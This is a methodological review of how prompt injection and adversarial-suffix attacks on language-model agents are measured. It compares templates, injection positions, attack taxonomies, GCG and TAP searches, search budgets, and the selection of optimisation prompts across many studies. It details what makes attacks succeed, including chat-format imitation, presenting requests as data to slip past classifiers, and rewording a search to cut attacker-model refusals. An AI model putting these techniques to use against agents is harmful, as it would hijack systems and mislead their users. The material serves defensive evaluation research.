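For Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate is 7.3% averaged over the six templates, 23.5% with the best single template, and 28.9% if a case counts as a success when at least one template works. A paper could report any of these as its attack success rate. The average describes an attacker who picks a template at random, the second an attacker who knows which template works best, and the third an attacker who can try them all. For SecOPD, the rate for at least one template equals the sum of the six individual rates, so, apart from rounding, no case had more than one successful template.

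Trying six templates also gives the attacker six attempts, and some of the increase may come from repetition alone. Running the best template six times would show how much the variety adds. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, the best of three templates succeeded on 69% of prompts for Mistral-7B, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Some of that difference may also come from repetition.

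The three defended versions of Qwen were also trained on similar attacks, including plain requests and fake completions, which partly explains their low rates. A test of whether a defence works more generally must include at least some types of attack that were not in the training data.

Templates can also succeed too often for a test to distinguish between them. When Liu and colleagues tried six templates on the paper reviews in LongPIBench, all six succeeded every time against one of the models. A harder task might reveal differences between the templates.

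### Where the instruction appears

An instruction planted in a file can succeed only if the agent reads it and then obeys it:

ASR = P(reads) × P(obeys, given that it reads).

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) measured both factors for instructions in the README files of ten code repositories. The agents reached the instruction in about 75% to 86% of runs regardless of its position, so position mainly affected whether they obeyed it.

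| Type of instruction | Start of file | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| With imitated chat formatting | 6% | 7% | 20% |

The imitated formatting makes the agent ten times as likely to obey an instruction at the end of the file, but makes no clear difference at the start. The paper's explanation is that by the end of a file, an agent has read enough to treat a plain instruction as part of the documentation, whereas imitated formatting can look like a new message. This is plausible, but ten repositories are too few for differences of a few points to be very reliable.

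The best position also varies between models. *SecOPD* found that putting a plain request after the data instead of before it worked better on the undefended model, much better on Meta-SecAlign, and slightly worse on GRPO. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that try to plant an entry in an agent's long-term memory, using 100 documents and five positions. With Kimi K2.6, attacks placed before the document planted an entry in 0% of cases for one type of goal and 6% for another. Positions inside the document worked much better, so a test that always put the attack first would have made Kimi look almost immune. With GPT-5.5, position made only a modest difference.

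*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) varied the order in which an agent read its sources, using 24 orders and 1,440 tests, and found little change in the success rate. The choice of source for the attack and the attack's position within that source mattered more. If this holds for other agents, evaluators can save effort by fixing the reading order and varying the source and position.

Moving the injected text can also change the threat model. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks inside the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and attacks at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time. When the attack was an instruction to override the task, the rates were 37% and 58%. But an outsider who can edit a specification sheet usually can't write directly in the prompt, so the higher rates apply to a more powerful attacker.

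Software often converts a web page before passing it to a model, and the conversion also affects how often injections succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested real injections on 13 models. The injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the model received the page as plain text, 1.1% as HTML and 0.2% as the raw response from the server. Converting a page to plain text removes cues that might distinguish an injected instruction from the rest of the page. However, the models often failed to produce usable output from HTML or raw responses, so the lower rates are not good evidence of resistance. The evaluator should use the same conversion as the product under test.

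### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Each benchmark combines a particular set of templates, tasks and goals, and different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Shah and colleagues tested undefended models on three benchmarks. In Open-Prompt-Injection, attacks succeeded about half as often against Gemma-4-E4B as against Qwen3-8B (24.4% versus 45.4%). They succeeded more often against Gemma in AlpacaFarm (76.9% versus 64.8%) and about equally often against both models in SEP (73.6% versus 73.9%). Because the benchmarks differ in several ways, these averages don't show why the results differ.

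Chang and colleagues propose nine dimensions for describing such differences, each with two categories. They include a dimension only if it affects what a defence has to do.

| Dimension | Common category | Rarer category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted | The system treats it as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts each contain a part |
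| Visibility | The user can see the text | The text is hidden, for example in a web page's code |
| Interpretability | A person can understand it directly | It needs decoding or translation |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies | It applies only under a stated condition |
| Agent's state | The attack leaves memory and settings alone | It changes them, affecting later tasks |
| Topic | The attack is unrelated to the user's task | It concerns the same subject |
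| Effect | It changes which actions the agent takes | It changes only the content of an action or answer |
| User's task | The attacker wants the task to fail | The attacker wants it to succeed as well |

These labels describe the attacker's intention, so they stay the same whether or not the attack works, but some of them depend on the user's request or the system.

A real attack on Microsoft's Copilot shows why the rarer categories matter. A document about Albert Einstein contained a visible instruction telling Copilot to write the summary the user wanted and then ask whether it was helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations. A test that stopped after the summary would have recorded a correct answer and no hijack.

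Chang and colleagues classified six publicly documented attacks, including this one. In most benchmarks, the attacks are mainly visible, readable, unconditional and contained in a single text, and they don't change the agent's state. Five of the six real attacks differ from this in at least one way. Chang and colleagues chose the six for their variety, so we can't infer how common such attacks are, but some attacks in the categories that are rarer in benchmarks have worked on real products.

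### Why size is not coverage

The researchers then examined nine benchmarks: AgentDojo, IPIArena, LLMail-Inject, WASP, AgentPI, DualView, Sleeper Memory, Trojan Hippo and StepJack. Because nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 possible types of attack, they looked at pairs of categories, such as hidden and conditional. The 36 pairs of dimensions have four combinations each, or 144 in total.

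Together, the nine benchmarks leave 19 of the 144 combinations (13%) untested. Of the 36 combinations of two rarer categories, 15 (42%) are untested, compared with 4 of the other 108 (4%). Someone who ran all nine benchmarks would still know little about how these properties work together.

Adding more cases doesn't necessarily fill such gaps. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, but only four scenarios. A single attack falls into one category on each dimension, so it covers 36 of the 144 pairwise combinations. If all the combinations were feasible in one system, six carefully chosen attacks could cover them all, which is more than the nine existing benchmarks cover together. Those six attacks would still be a very poor benchmark for estimating a success rate.

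The count may understate or overstate coverage. Chang and colleagues labelled LLMail-Inject by scenario, not by individual attack, so they may have missed variety in the texts that competitors wrote. Some benchmarks don't state whether the system trusts the source, so a few of the gaps may be missing information instead of missing tests. But a combination counts as covered if it is tested even once, even if it makes up a tiny share of the cases and hardly affects the overall rate.

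The nine dimensions also leave out most of the differences between templates. A plain request and a claim of authority can fall into the same category on all nine, yet the choice of template made a large difference to results on AgentDojo. A good prompt set therefore needs to vary in wording as well as along these dimensions.

Labelling an existing prompt set is cheap. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less expensive models, labelled 1,049 cases for less than a dollar. Some labels need a clear convention because people can reasonably disagree about, for example, whether booking a hotel and booking a flight are the same topic.

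### Forty cases and their altered versions

To see whether the gaps affect results, Chang and colleagues randomly chose one attack for each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. The model could change both the attack and the user's task. An automatic check of the labels accepted 35 versions on the first attempt and the other five within three. The check didn't test whether the attacks worked, so it didn't select for successful ones.

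They ran both sets on GPT-5.6 Luna, alone and with four defences, and on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

| System | Successes on 40 original cases | Successes on 40 altered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no defence | 0 | 7 (17.5%) |
| Luna with CaMeL | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Luna with MELON | 0 | 8 (20.0%) |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | 0 | 3 (7.5%) |
| Luna with PromptArmor | 0 | 3 (7.5%) |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0 | 7 (17.5%) |

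The altered cases show that Luna can be vulnerable and that some defences are better than others. With only the original cases, Luna seems not to need a defence, and all the defences look equally good. The defences also differ in how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. The DeBERTa detector, a small model that classifies text as malicious or harmless, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, each let three attacks through. But the agent completed 90% of the user tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. With CaMeL, it completed 27.5%.

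The dimensions probably explain MELON's result. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and looks for actions that occur in both runs, since these probably come from an injection. If an injected instruction applies only when the user asks for a particular thing, masking the request can keep the attack from triggering in the second run. Eight attacks succeeded with MELON and seven without a defence, a difference of only one case, so there is no evidence that MELON made Luna more vulnerable.

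With 40 cases, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for 7 successes runs from about 9% to 32%, and even 0 successes is compatible with a true rate up to about 9%. The evidence that the two sets differ is stronger, because the same version succeeded in all seven pairs with different outcomes. If the two versions were equally effective, a result this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time.

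However, the researchers chose Luna partly because it had a perfect score on the original cases. Such a model can only do equally well or worse on the altered cases, so the selection may explain some of the contrast. Testing several models without looking at their scores first would avoid this.

The experiment also can't tell us which change made the attacks work. On-topic attacks that change only content resemble the near goals of NTBench, and these alone might explain the result. The conditions might have helped as well, and so might the new wording. To separate the three properties, a tester could write all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each case, keeping the wording as similar as possible. The effect of conditionality would then be

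mean ASR of the four conditional versions − mean ASR of the four unconditional versions,

and the effects of the other two properties would follow in the same way. For 40 cases, this takes 320 runs per model, about a third of the number in the full AgentDojo benchmark.

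## Choosing the search method and its budget

Templates cover only a few ways to phrase a request, and a determined attacker will look for better ones. Many evaluators therefore run a search, which tries many wordings and keeps those that come closest to working. The measured success rate is still only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, and the gap depends on how the evaluator searched and when they stopped.

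### Searching with the model's gradients

With white-box access, an attacker can tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the attacker can calculate the probability of the exact response they want, even when the model writes something else. The search turns this into a single number to reduce, called the loss. For optimisation prompts I₁ to I_N, a suffix S and a target response consisting of the tokens r₁ to r_K,

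L(S) = −Σⱼ Σₖ log p(rₖ | Iⱼ, S, r₁ … rₖ₋₁).

The inner sum is the log probability of the whole target response to one prompt, and the outer sum adds these log probabilities across all the prompts. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the target response to every prompt, and it grows as that response becomes less likely.

The loss can fall for a long time before any attack succeeds. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 80%, the complete response has a probability of about 1%. At 90% per token it is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. An evaluator who counts only complete responses would see almost no progress at first and then a sudden jump.

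The usual way to reduce a loss is to change the input slightly in a direction that helps, but nobody can change a token slightly. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks in 2023, gets around this by using the gradient only to suggest replacements. Each step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token took that position.
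2. For each position, list the replacements that look most promising.
3. Make a batch of new suffixes, each with one random replacement from these lists.
4. Calculate the true loss of every suffix in the batch and keep the suffix with the lowest.

Liu and colleagues, whose attacker plants a string in a PDF without knowing what the reader will ask, adapted GCG to this problem in March 2024. Their version, M-GCG, adds momentum, which means that each step also uses the gradient from the steps before it:

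Gₜ ← Gₜ + μGₜ₋₁,

with μ = 1 in their experiments. Momentum should make the search less sensitive to the peculiarities of a single step. They tuned strings of 150 tokens on only five examples, using 1,000 steps of 256 candidates each, and tested them on 1,400 cases from seven language tasks. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is now old.

| What the attacker wants | ASR with GCG | ASR with M-GCG |
|---|---|---|
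| A fixed response | 79% | 81% |
| Fixed content, then an answer to the user | 14% | 35% |
| An answer to the user that includes the attacker's content | 29% | 34% |

Momentum barely changed the success rate when the goal was a fixed response, but more than doubled it when the goal was fixed content followed by an answer. Three handwritten attacks scored 0% on every task and kind of goal, so an evaluator who had used only those would have thought Llama 2 was immune.

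Liu and colleagues also tested five simple defences, such as rephrasing the document or reminding the model of its task. Strings tuned without the defences lost 32% of their effectiveness for fixed responses, while strings tuned to account for them lost only 15%. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from tuning the strings on a system without the defences.

GCG is still in use. In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues use it to tune an injected instruction for each case and to tune one reusable separator that goes between the document and the instruction.

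### Stopping after 500 steps or 1,000

In their 2024 preprint, Huang and colleagues ran M-GCG on Llama 2 with ten target sentences. They tuned each suffix on 50 optimisation prompts, then tested both the version from step 500 and the final version on 1,000 test prompts. They compared the results with those of their own search, which adds the optimisation prompts gradually.

| Type of target sentence | M-GCG, 500 steps | M-GCG, up to 1,000 steps | Huang and colleagues' search |
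|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 24.8% | 65.1% | 92.6% |
| Bomb | 0.0% | 4.3% | 93.5% |
| Fraud | 79.8% | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Virus | 0.0% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Murder | 93.6% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| Phishing | 88.6% | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Financial | 94.3% | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Drug | 0.0% | 93.5% | 82.9% |
| Racism | 92.8% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Suicide | 68.7% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Average | 54.26% | 83.84% | 90.94% |

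The first two columns of figures use the same model, targets and prompts, and differ only in the stopping point. The "virus" and "drug" sentences account for 62% of the total increase, because their success rates rose from zero to about 90%. The "murder", "financial" and "racism" sentences each gained less than seven points. An evaluator who tested only those three would have concluded that 500 steps were enough.

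The exact-match rule probably contributes to these jumps, because a suffix that gets 19 of 20 tokens right still scores zero. The success rate therefore could not show any such partial improvement in the "virus" suffix before step 500, though the loss might have.

The "threatening" search met its stopping rule early, after about 541 steps. Its success rate rose by 40 points in the last 41 steps, so it might have kept rising if the search had continued. Stopping as soon as a suffix works on the optimisation prompts saves time, but the suffix may then do much worse on the test prompts than one from a longer search.

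The results for the "bomb" sentence show most clearly why a failed search shouldn't be treated as evidence of robustness. After 1,000 steps of M-GCG, the suffix worked on 4.3% of test prompts, while a suffix from the other search worked on 93.5% with the same model and target. But M-GCG did better on seven of the other targets, so neither search is always better. Taking the better suffix for each target gives an average of 96.3%, higher than either search achieved alone.

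Searching is slow, which gives evaluators a practical reason to stop early. In Huang and colleagues' search, one step with all 50 prompts took about 191 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so a thousand steps would take 53 hours for a single target. Calculating gradients takes only 3% of that time, and checking candidates against every prompt takes most of the rest.

Luck may also affect the result. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) notes that several studies have found GCG highly sensitive to its starting text. Huang and colleagues give one figure per target and stopping point, so we can't tell how much starting from different text would have changed the table.

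### Searching without the weights

Most attackers can see only what a model writes or does, so black-box searches usually use a second language model to propose attacks. In the simplest version, this attacker model reads the earlier attempts and their results, then writes a revision. A tree search develops several lines of revision at once and drops the least promising. A genetic search keeps a larger population of attempts and produces variants of the best ones. Other researchers train the attacker model itself, rewarding it when an attack works. This training is difficult when nearly every attempt fails, because the attacker model then learns nothing from most of them. The trained attacker from *Learning to Inject* avoids this problem by comparing each candidate with the best one so far, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoDojo*.

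*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a tree search called TAP on 80 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In TAP, GPT-5 wrote the attacks and GPT-5 mini scored the agent's reaction from 1 to 10. The search ran for up to five rounds and kept at most eight candidates after each. GCG ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, for a total of about 205,000.

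| Search | ASR | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned for one task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, tuned for many tasks | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, tuned for one task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, tuned for many tasks | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP needs less access to the model and less time, yet it succeeded almost twice as often. An evaluator who ran only the white-box attack, assuming that such attacks are always stronger, would have underestimated the risk by almost half.

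The gradients seem to have been of little use here. When Hofer and colleagues chose the replacement tokens at random, the success rate on two of the four AgentDojo environments was about 33%, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. The random version still used the loss to pick the best candidate, so access to the model's probabilities may still help. The loss was an imperfect guide, though, because it measured how likely the agent was to announce that it would carry out the attacker's task, while the attack counted as successful only if the agent did so.

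The placement of the tuned tokens also affected the success rate. With 30 tuned tokens, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time on office tasks when half the tokens came before the attacker's request and half after it, 8% when all of them came before it, and 3% when all of them came after it.

The choice of attacker model was especially important for TAP. When GPT-5 mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for attacks on one task, and from 45.2% to 10.7% for attacks on many tasks. Readers therefore learn little about a search method's strength from its name unless the evaluator also names the attacker model.

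An attacker model may also refuse to help. Hofer and colleagues found that 37% of the searches they examined with GPT-5 mini initially ended with an empty attack, and another 10% with a written refusal. Some attacks warned the target that they were prompt injections. Presenting the work as a security assessment and penalising refusals cut the combined share of empty attacks and written refusals from about 47% to 23%. An evaluator who doesn't check for refusals could mistake the attacker model's safety training for the target's robustness.

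Errors by the model that scores the attempts can also end a search before it finds a working attack, because the search stops once the score is high enough. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that GPT-5 mini judged successful had worked.

GPT-5 was much harder to hijack than Qwen3-4B. Against GPT-5, TAP attacks tuned for many tasks succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but at least one of four independent searches succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Attacks tuned for one task succeeded nearly as often on average, at 4.5%, but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs. Two searches with similar average success rates can therefore find very different numbers of vulnerable task pairs.

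Evaluators who don't have a commercial model's weights sometimes tune an attack on an open model and transfer it to the commercial one. Hofer and colleagues tried this with GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who relied on transfer would have missed most of the weaknesses that TAP found by attacking GPT-5 directly.

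### Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks

The usual argument for adaptive attacks is that defences look strong against fixed text but fail once the attacker can respond to them. NIST's human testers demonstrated this early on by raising the attack success rate against an unchanged agent from 11% to 81%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences and a new one, RETA.

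On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each existing defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Against PIGuard, a classifier that filters out suspicious text, the success rate rose from at most 5.7% with fixed attacks to 50.0% with adaptive ones.

These figures come from different sets of cases, however. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, because a search takes many runs per case. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases, ten from each of four environments, from those in which at least one of six simple fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended model. They preferred cases in which the agent had also completed the user's task. This selection makes sense for a stress test, but part of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% could come from easier cases instead of better attacks.

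Running the fixed attacks against each defence on the same 40 cases would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give the success rates from that test. The next best comparison is between each defence and the undefended model on the same set of cases.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Average of five fixed attacks, 420 cases | Average of six adaptive attacks, 40 cases | Genetic search alone, 40 cases |
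|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks by 90% but did not lower the rate for adaptive attacks. Meta-SecAlign cut the rate by 89% for fixed attacks and 61% for adaptive ones. Each reduction compares results on the same cases, so selecting easy cases can't explain them. These reductions support the paper's conclusion better than its 20-point headline gap does.

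The researchers chose the 40 cases because a simple fixed attack had worked on the undefended model in each one. They also ran the model without randomness, so those attacks should work again. Yet genetic search, the most successful of the adaptive attacks, hijacked the undefended model in only 23 of the 40 cases (top row of the table). In the other 17, it failed after up to 200 attempts.

The same caution applies to RETA's low rates. Its adaptive average of 2.9% is seven successes in 240 searches. The successful searches took a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 for Meta-SecAlign, and He and colleagues present this difference as a sign of strength. The comparison is weak because there were only seven successes and the unit of iteration differs for each attack. If attacks on RETA do take longer, a larger budget might also raise its rate more than it raises the other defences' rates.

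RETA's training may favour it in some of these tests. Its developers trained it on attacks from a model that had learned to attack by trial and error, and three of the six adaptive attacks in the test work in a similar way. Those three succeeded in 0%, 0% and 2.5% of cases, while genetic search, which works differently, succeeded in 7.5%. The differences amount to only a few cases, but they are a good reason to test a defence with a kind of search its developers did not use in training.

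### When the adaptive attack does worse

Ma and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal cases by running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 389 cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack was the "important instructions" template. In AutoDojo, their adaptive attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro sees the most successful attempts so far, works out why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. It learns only how many times each attempt worked, and it gets six revisions. These are the success rates on GPT-4o mini:

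| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard again stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against the adaptive one. It removes sentences that read like commands, and AutoDojo got past it by presenting the attacker's request as ordinary data, such as the payment details on a bill. CaMeL resisted both attacks, but with it the agent completed only 26.3% of the user's tasks when there was no attack, down from 66.7% without a defence.

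With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues tested 55 combinations of model and defence, including those with no defence, and the adaptive attack did worse in more than a quarter of them. The gaps were largest on weakly defended systems. On Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, for example, the fixed attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and the adaptive attack 34.7%.

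The main reason is that the test requires AutoDojo to return a newly written attack, even if one of the existing attacks it starts from, which include the fixed one, worked better. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what the new attacks could do by themselves, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

For undefended GPT-4o mini, that gives at least 58.6%. To estimate the risk from an adaptive attacker, an evaluator should therefore let the search fall back on the fixed attacks.

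More information did not always help the search either. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the classifier's scores and an explanation of why each attack on PIGuard had failed, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The new attacks were better at getting past the classifier but worse at persuading the agent. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful information, but a real search may not, so a more permissive threat model doesn't guarantee a stronger test.

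The budget also affects which attack looks strongest. Ma and colleagues first gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs as AutoDojo. Without a defence, the best of them succeeded in 23.1% of cases, less than half of AutoDojo's rate. Two of the four train an attacker model, which normally takes far more runs. With their published budgets, both improved against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences. A small equal budget is suitable for comparing attacks that need few runs, but the results are weak evidence of what an attacker with more runs could achieve.

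Some tests give attackers a far larger budget than AutoDojo's six revisions. According to Ma and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers full knowledge of each defence, ample computing power and help from human experts, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences that rely on prompts or filters. That result shows what attackers can achieve in principle, but six revisions are closer to what an ordinary attacker might try. Human experts are also hard to include in a benchmark that other researchers can rerun.

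Many defence papers rely on fixed attacks for their main results. On AgentDojo, the RAISED training method of Dhouib and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, but their threat model covers only fixed attacks. The 1.0% is good evidence of resistance to these, but PIGuard had an even lower rate and was still seriously vulnerable to adaptive attacks. RAISED might resist adaptive attacks better than PIGuard because it trains the model instead of filtering its input. Meta-SecAlign, which also relies on training, kept much more of its protection than PIGuard did under adaptive attack.

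Dhouib and colleagues also report how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that gives up early encounters fewer attacks. Evaluators who run adaptive searches need these figures just as much.

### Reporting success by number of attempts

Because success depends on the budget, a curve of success against attempts is more informative than a single rate. For example, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attacks would have succeeded in almost every case within 25 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some cases were much harder than others, which the single-attempt rate could not have shown.

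An "attempt" can mean a new wording, a repeat of the same wording, or a whole new search. Hofer and colleagues ran four searches for each task pair and tried each resulting attack six times, for a total of 24 final runs per pair, not counting the many runs within each search. Their 30% figure for GPT-5 counts success in at least one of the four searches, so it isn't comparable with the success rate for sending one email four times, which would take a real attacker much less effort.

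Some budgets are also hard to compare. In tests by He and colleagues, genetic search had 200 runs per case, one trained attacker had 260 and two others had 80 each. A lower success rate for an attack with 80 runs doesn't show that the method is weaker. To make such results usable, evaluators should state the attacker model, the number of runs on the target, the number of separate searches, the stopping rule and whether they tested the last attack or the best one. In GCG as Huang and colleagues describe it, each step replaces the current suffix even if every candidate is worse, so the last suffix may not be the best.

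A curve can also show whether the search was still improving when it ended. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two revisions, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Success rates on the banking and Slack tasks had levelled off by the sixth revision, but most of the increase on the travel tasks came later. An evaluator who saw only the overall rate after six revisions might have stopped there and underestimated the risk on the travel tasks.

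A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because it may mean only that this search is stuck. For the "bomb" sentence, the second 500 steps of M-GCG raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 0.0% to 4.3%, which could easily look like the model's limit. Trying a different kind of search is a better check than running the same one for longer.

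## Choosing the user prompts on which an attack is tuned

An attacker who can't see the user's request has to tune a universal suffix on a sample of other requests. If an evaluator imitating this attacker chooses the sample badly, the attack is weaker and the model looks safer than it is.

Huang and colleagues studied this choice in unusual detail. Their search method, POUGH, picks 50 optimisation prompts from a pool of 1,000 everyday Alpaca requests and tunes a suffix on them. They then counted successes on 1,000 test prompts, also from Alpaca. They did this for ten target sentences, each on a harmful subject such as fraud or drugs, and for four open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral.

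### Picking prompts that differ from one another

To measure how alike two prompts are, POUGH uses a language model's last hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. If e(I) is the list for prompt I, the similarity of prompts I and J is the cosine

sim(I, J) = e(I) · e(J) / (|e(I)| |e(J)|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ.

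There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick 50 prompts from 1,000, so nobody can compare them all. POUGH picks greedily, which means that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It starts with the least similar pair in the pool. It then adds whichever remaining prompt I has the lowest mean similarity to the set P chosen so far,

(1/|P|) Σ sim(I, J), summed over all J in P,

and repeats this step until it has 50 prompts.

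In an invented example, the pool contains four prompts and the attacker needs three. One asks for health tips, one for a healthy snack, one for the longest river in India and one for a horror story. Their similarities are:

| | Health tips | Healthy snack | Longest river | Horror story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health tips | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Healthy snack | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Longest river | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 |
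| Horror story | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

The health tips and horror story prompts are the least similar pair, so they go in first. The snack prompt has a mean similarity to them of (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, and the river prompt has (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. The river prompt therefore fills the remaining place, and the snack prompt is left out because it is too similar to the health tips.

With more prompts, a near-duplicate can still have a low mean similarity to the set. Suppose the set already has 40 prompts. A candidate that repeats one of them (a similarity of 1) and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other 39 has a mean of 0.22. It would be chosen over a candidate with a similarity of 0.3 to all 40, even though only the second adds something new. The 50 prompts that Huang and colleagues list include two requests for a horror story, two questions about rivers and three geometry problems.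 They describe the prompts as very different in meaning, which is fair for most of the list. Picking the candidate that is least similar to its closest match in the set would guard against such repeats.

### Ordering the prompts and adding them one by one

POUGH also sorts the 50 prompts by their similarity to the target sentence. According to the paper's text, the most similar prompt goes first, but the pseudocode sorts them in the opposite order, because it swaps two neighbouring prompts whenever the earlier one is more similar to the target. Anyone who reimplements the method has to guess which order produced the results. The order may matter, because Huang and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that starting with the least similar prompts made the search converge faster but lowered the success rate by about 10%. The final paper leaves out this comparison.

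The published list of prompts runs roughly from longest to shortest. If the search used this order, the similarity scores may reflect a prompt's length as much as its meaning.

The search starts with only the first prompt and tunes the suffix with GCG steps. After each step, it checks the suffix on all the prompts in use and adds the next prompt if the suffix works on at least 80% of them. The search ends when the suffix works on at least 80% of all 50 prompts, or after 1,000 steps. Under this threshold, the suffix has to work on every prompt while fewer than five are in use, but can fail on up to ten once all 50 are.

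Huang and colleagues measure the cost of a search by adding up the number of prompts in use at every step. M-GCG uses all 50 from the start, so 500 steps cost 25,000 of these prompt-steps. POUGH adds at most one prompt per step, so it needs at least

1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275.

For the "threatening" target on Llama 2, the search finished after 2,092 steps, so most of the later prompts must have needed only a step or two each. Once a suffix worked on a fair number of varied prompts, it usually worked on the next one with little or no further tuning.

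With this schedule but without POUGH's selection or ordering, the average success rate over ten targets on Llama 2 was 85.5%, using an average of 7,613 prompt-steps. M-GCG reached 54.3% after 25,000 prompt-steps and 83.8% when allowed up to 50,000. The schedule therefore greatly reduced the computation needed, but its success rate was only slightly higher than M-GCG's at the larger limit.

Zou and colleagues had already added prompts one at a time in 2023, according to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), a study of jailbreaks. That study's own searches use all the prompts at once, also to save computing. Which approach takes less computing probably depends on how often the search gets stuck on a prompt.

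### From 5% to 92.6% on the same model

Huang and colleagues tested how much the optimisation prompts matter by changing them while keeping the model, the search and the "threatening" target the same.

| Optimisation prompts | ASR on the test prompts |
|---|---|
| 50 near-duplicates of one request | 5% |
| 10 prompts chosen for variety | 46.4% |
| 50 prompts, one from each of 50 clusters | 77.1% |
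| 50 random prompts, five separate draws | 80.0%, 81.4%, 83.7%, 86.1%, 90.1% |
| 50 prompts chosen for low variety | 82.8% |
| 50 prompts chosen for high variety | 92.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the 50 near-duplicates, all versions of a request for three pieces of health advice. Suffixes tuned on them worked on only slightly more test prompts than suffixes tuned on one ordinary prompt, which worked on 0.6% on average. Suffixes tuned on ten varied prompts worked on about nine times as many test prompts as those tuned on the near-duplicates.

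A likely reason is that a suffix can depend on anything shared by the prompts it was optimised on. The prompts here shared a subject, the number three and much of their wording, and few of the test prompts have any of these features. Huang and colleagues point out that a suffix may work on all the near-duplicates and still fail on other prompts.

The test used only one subject, and GPT-4 wrote the near-duplicates, while the other prompts came from Alpaca. But the worst random set did 75 points better than the near-duplicates, and nothing else in the results suggests that luck or a change of source could produce a gap that large.

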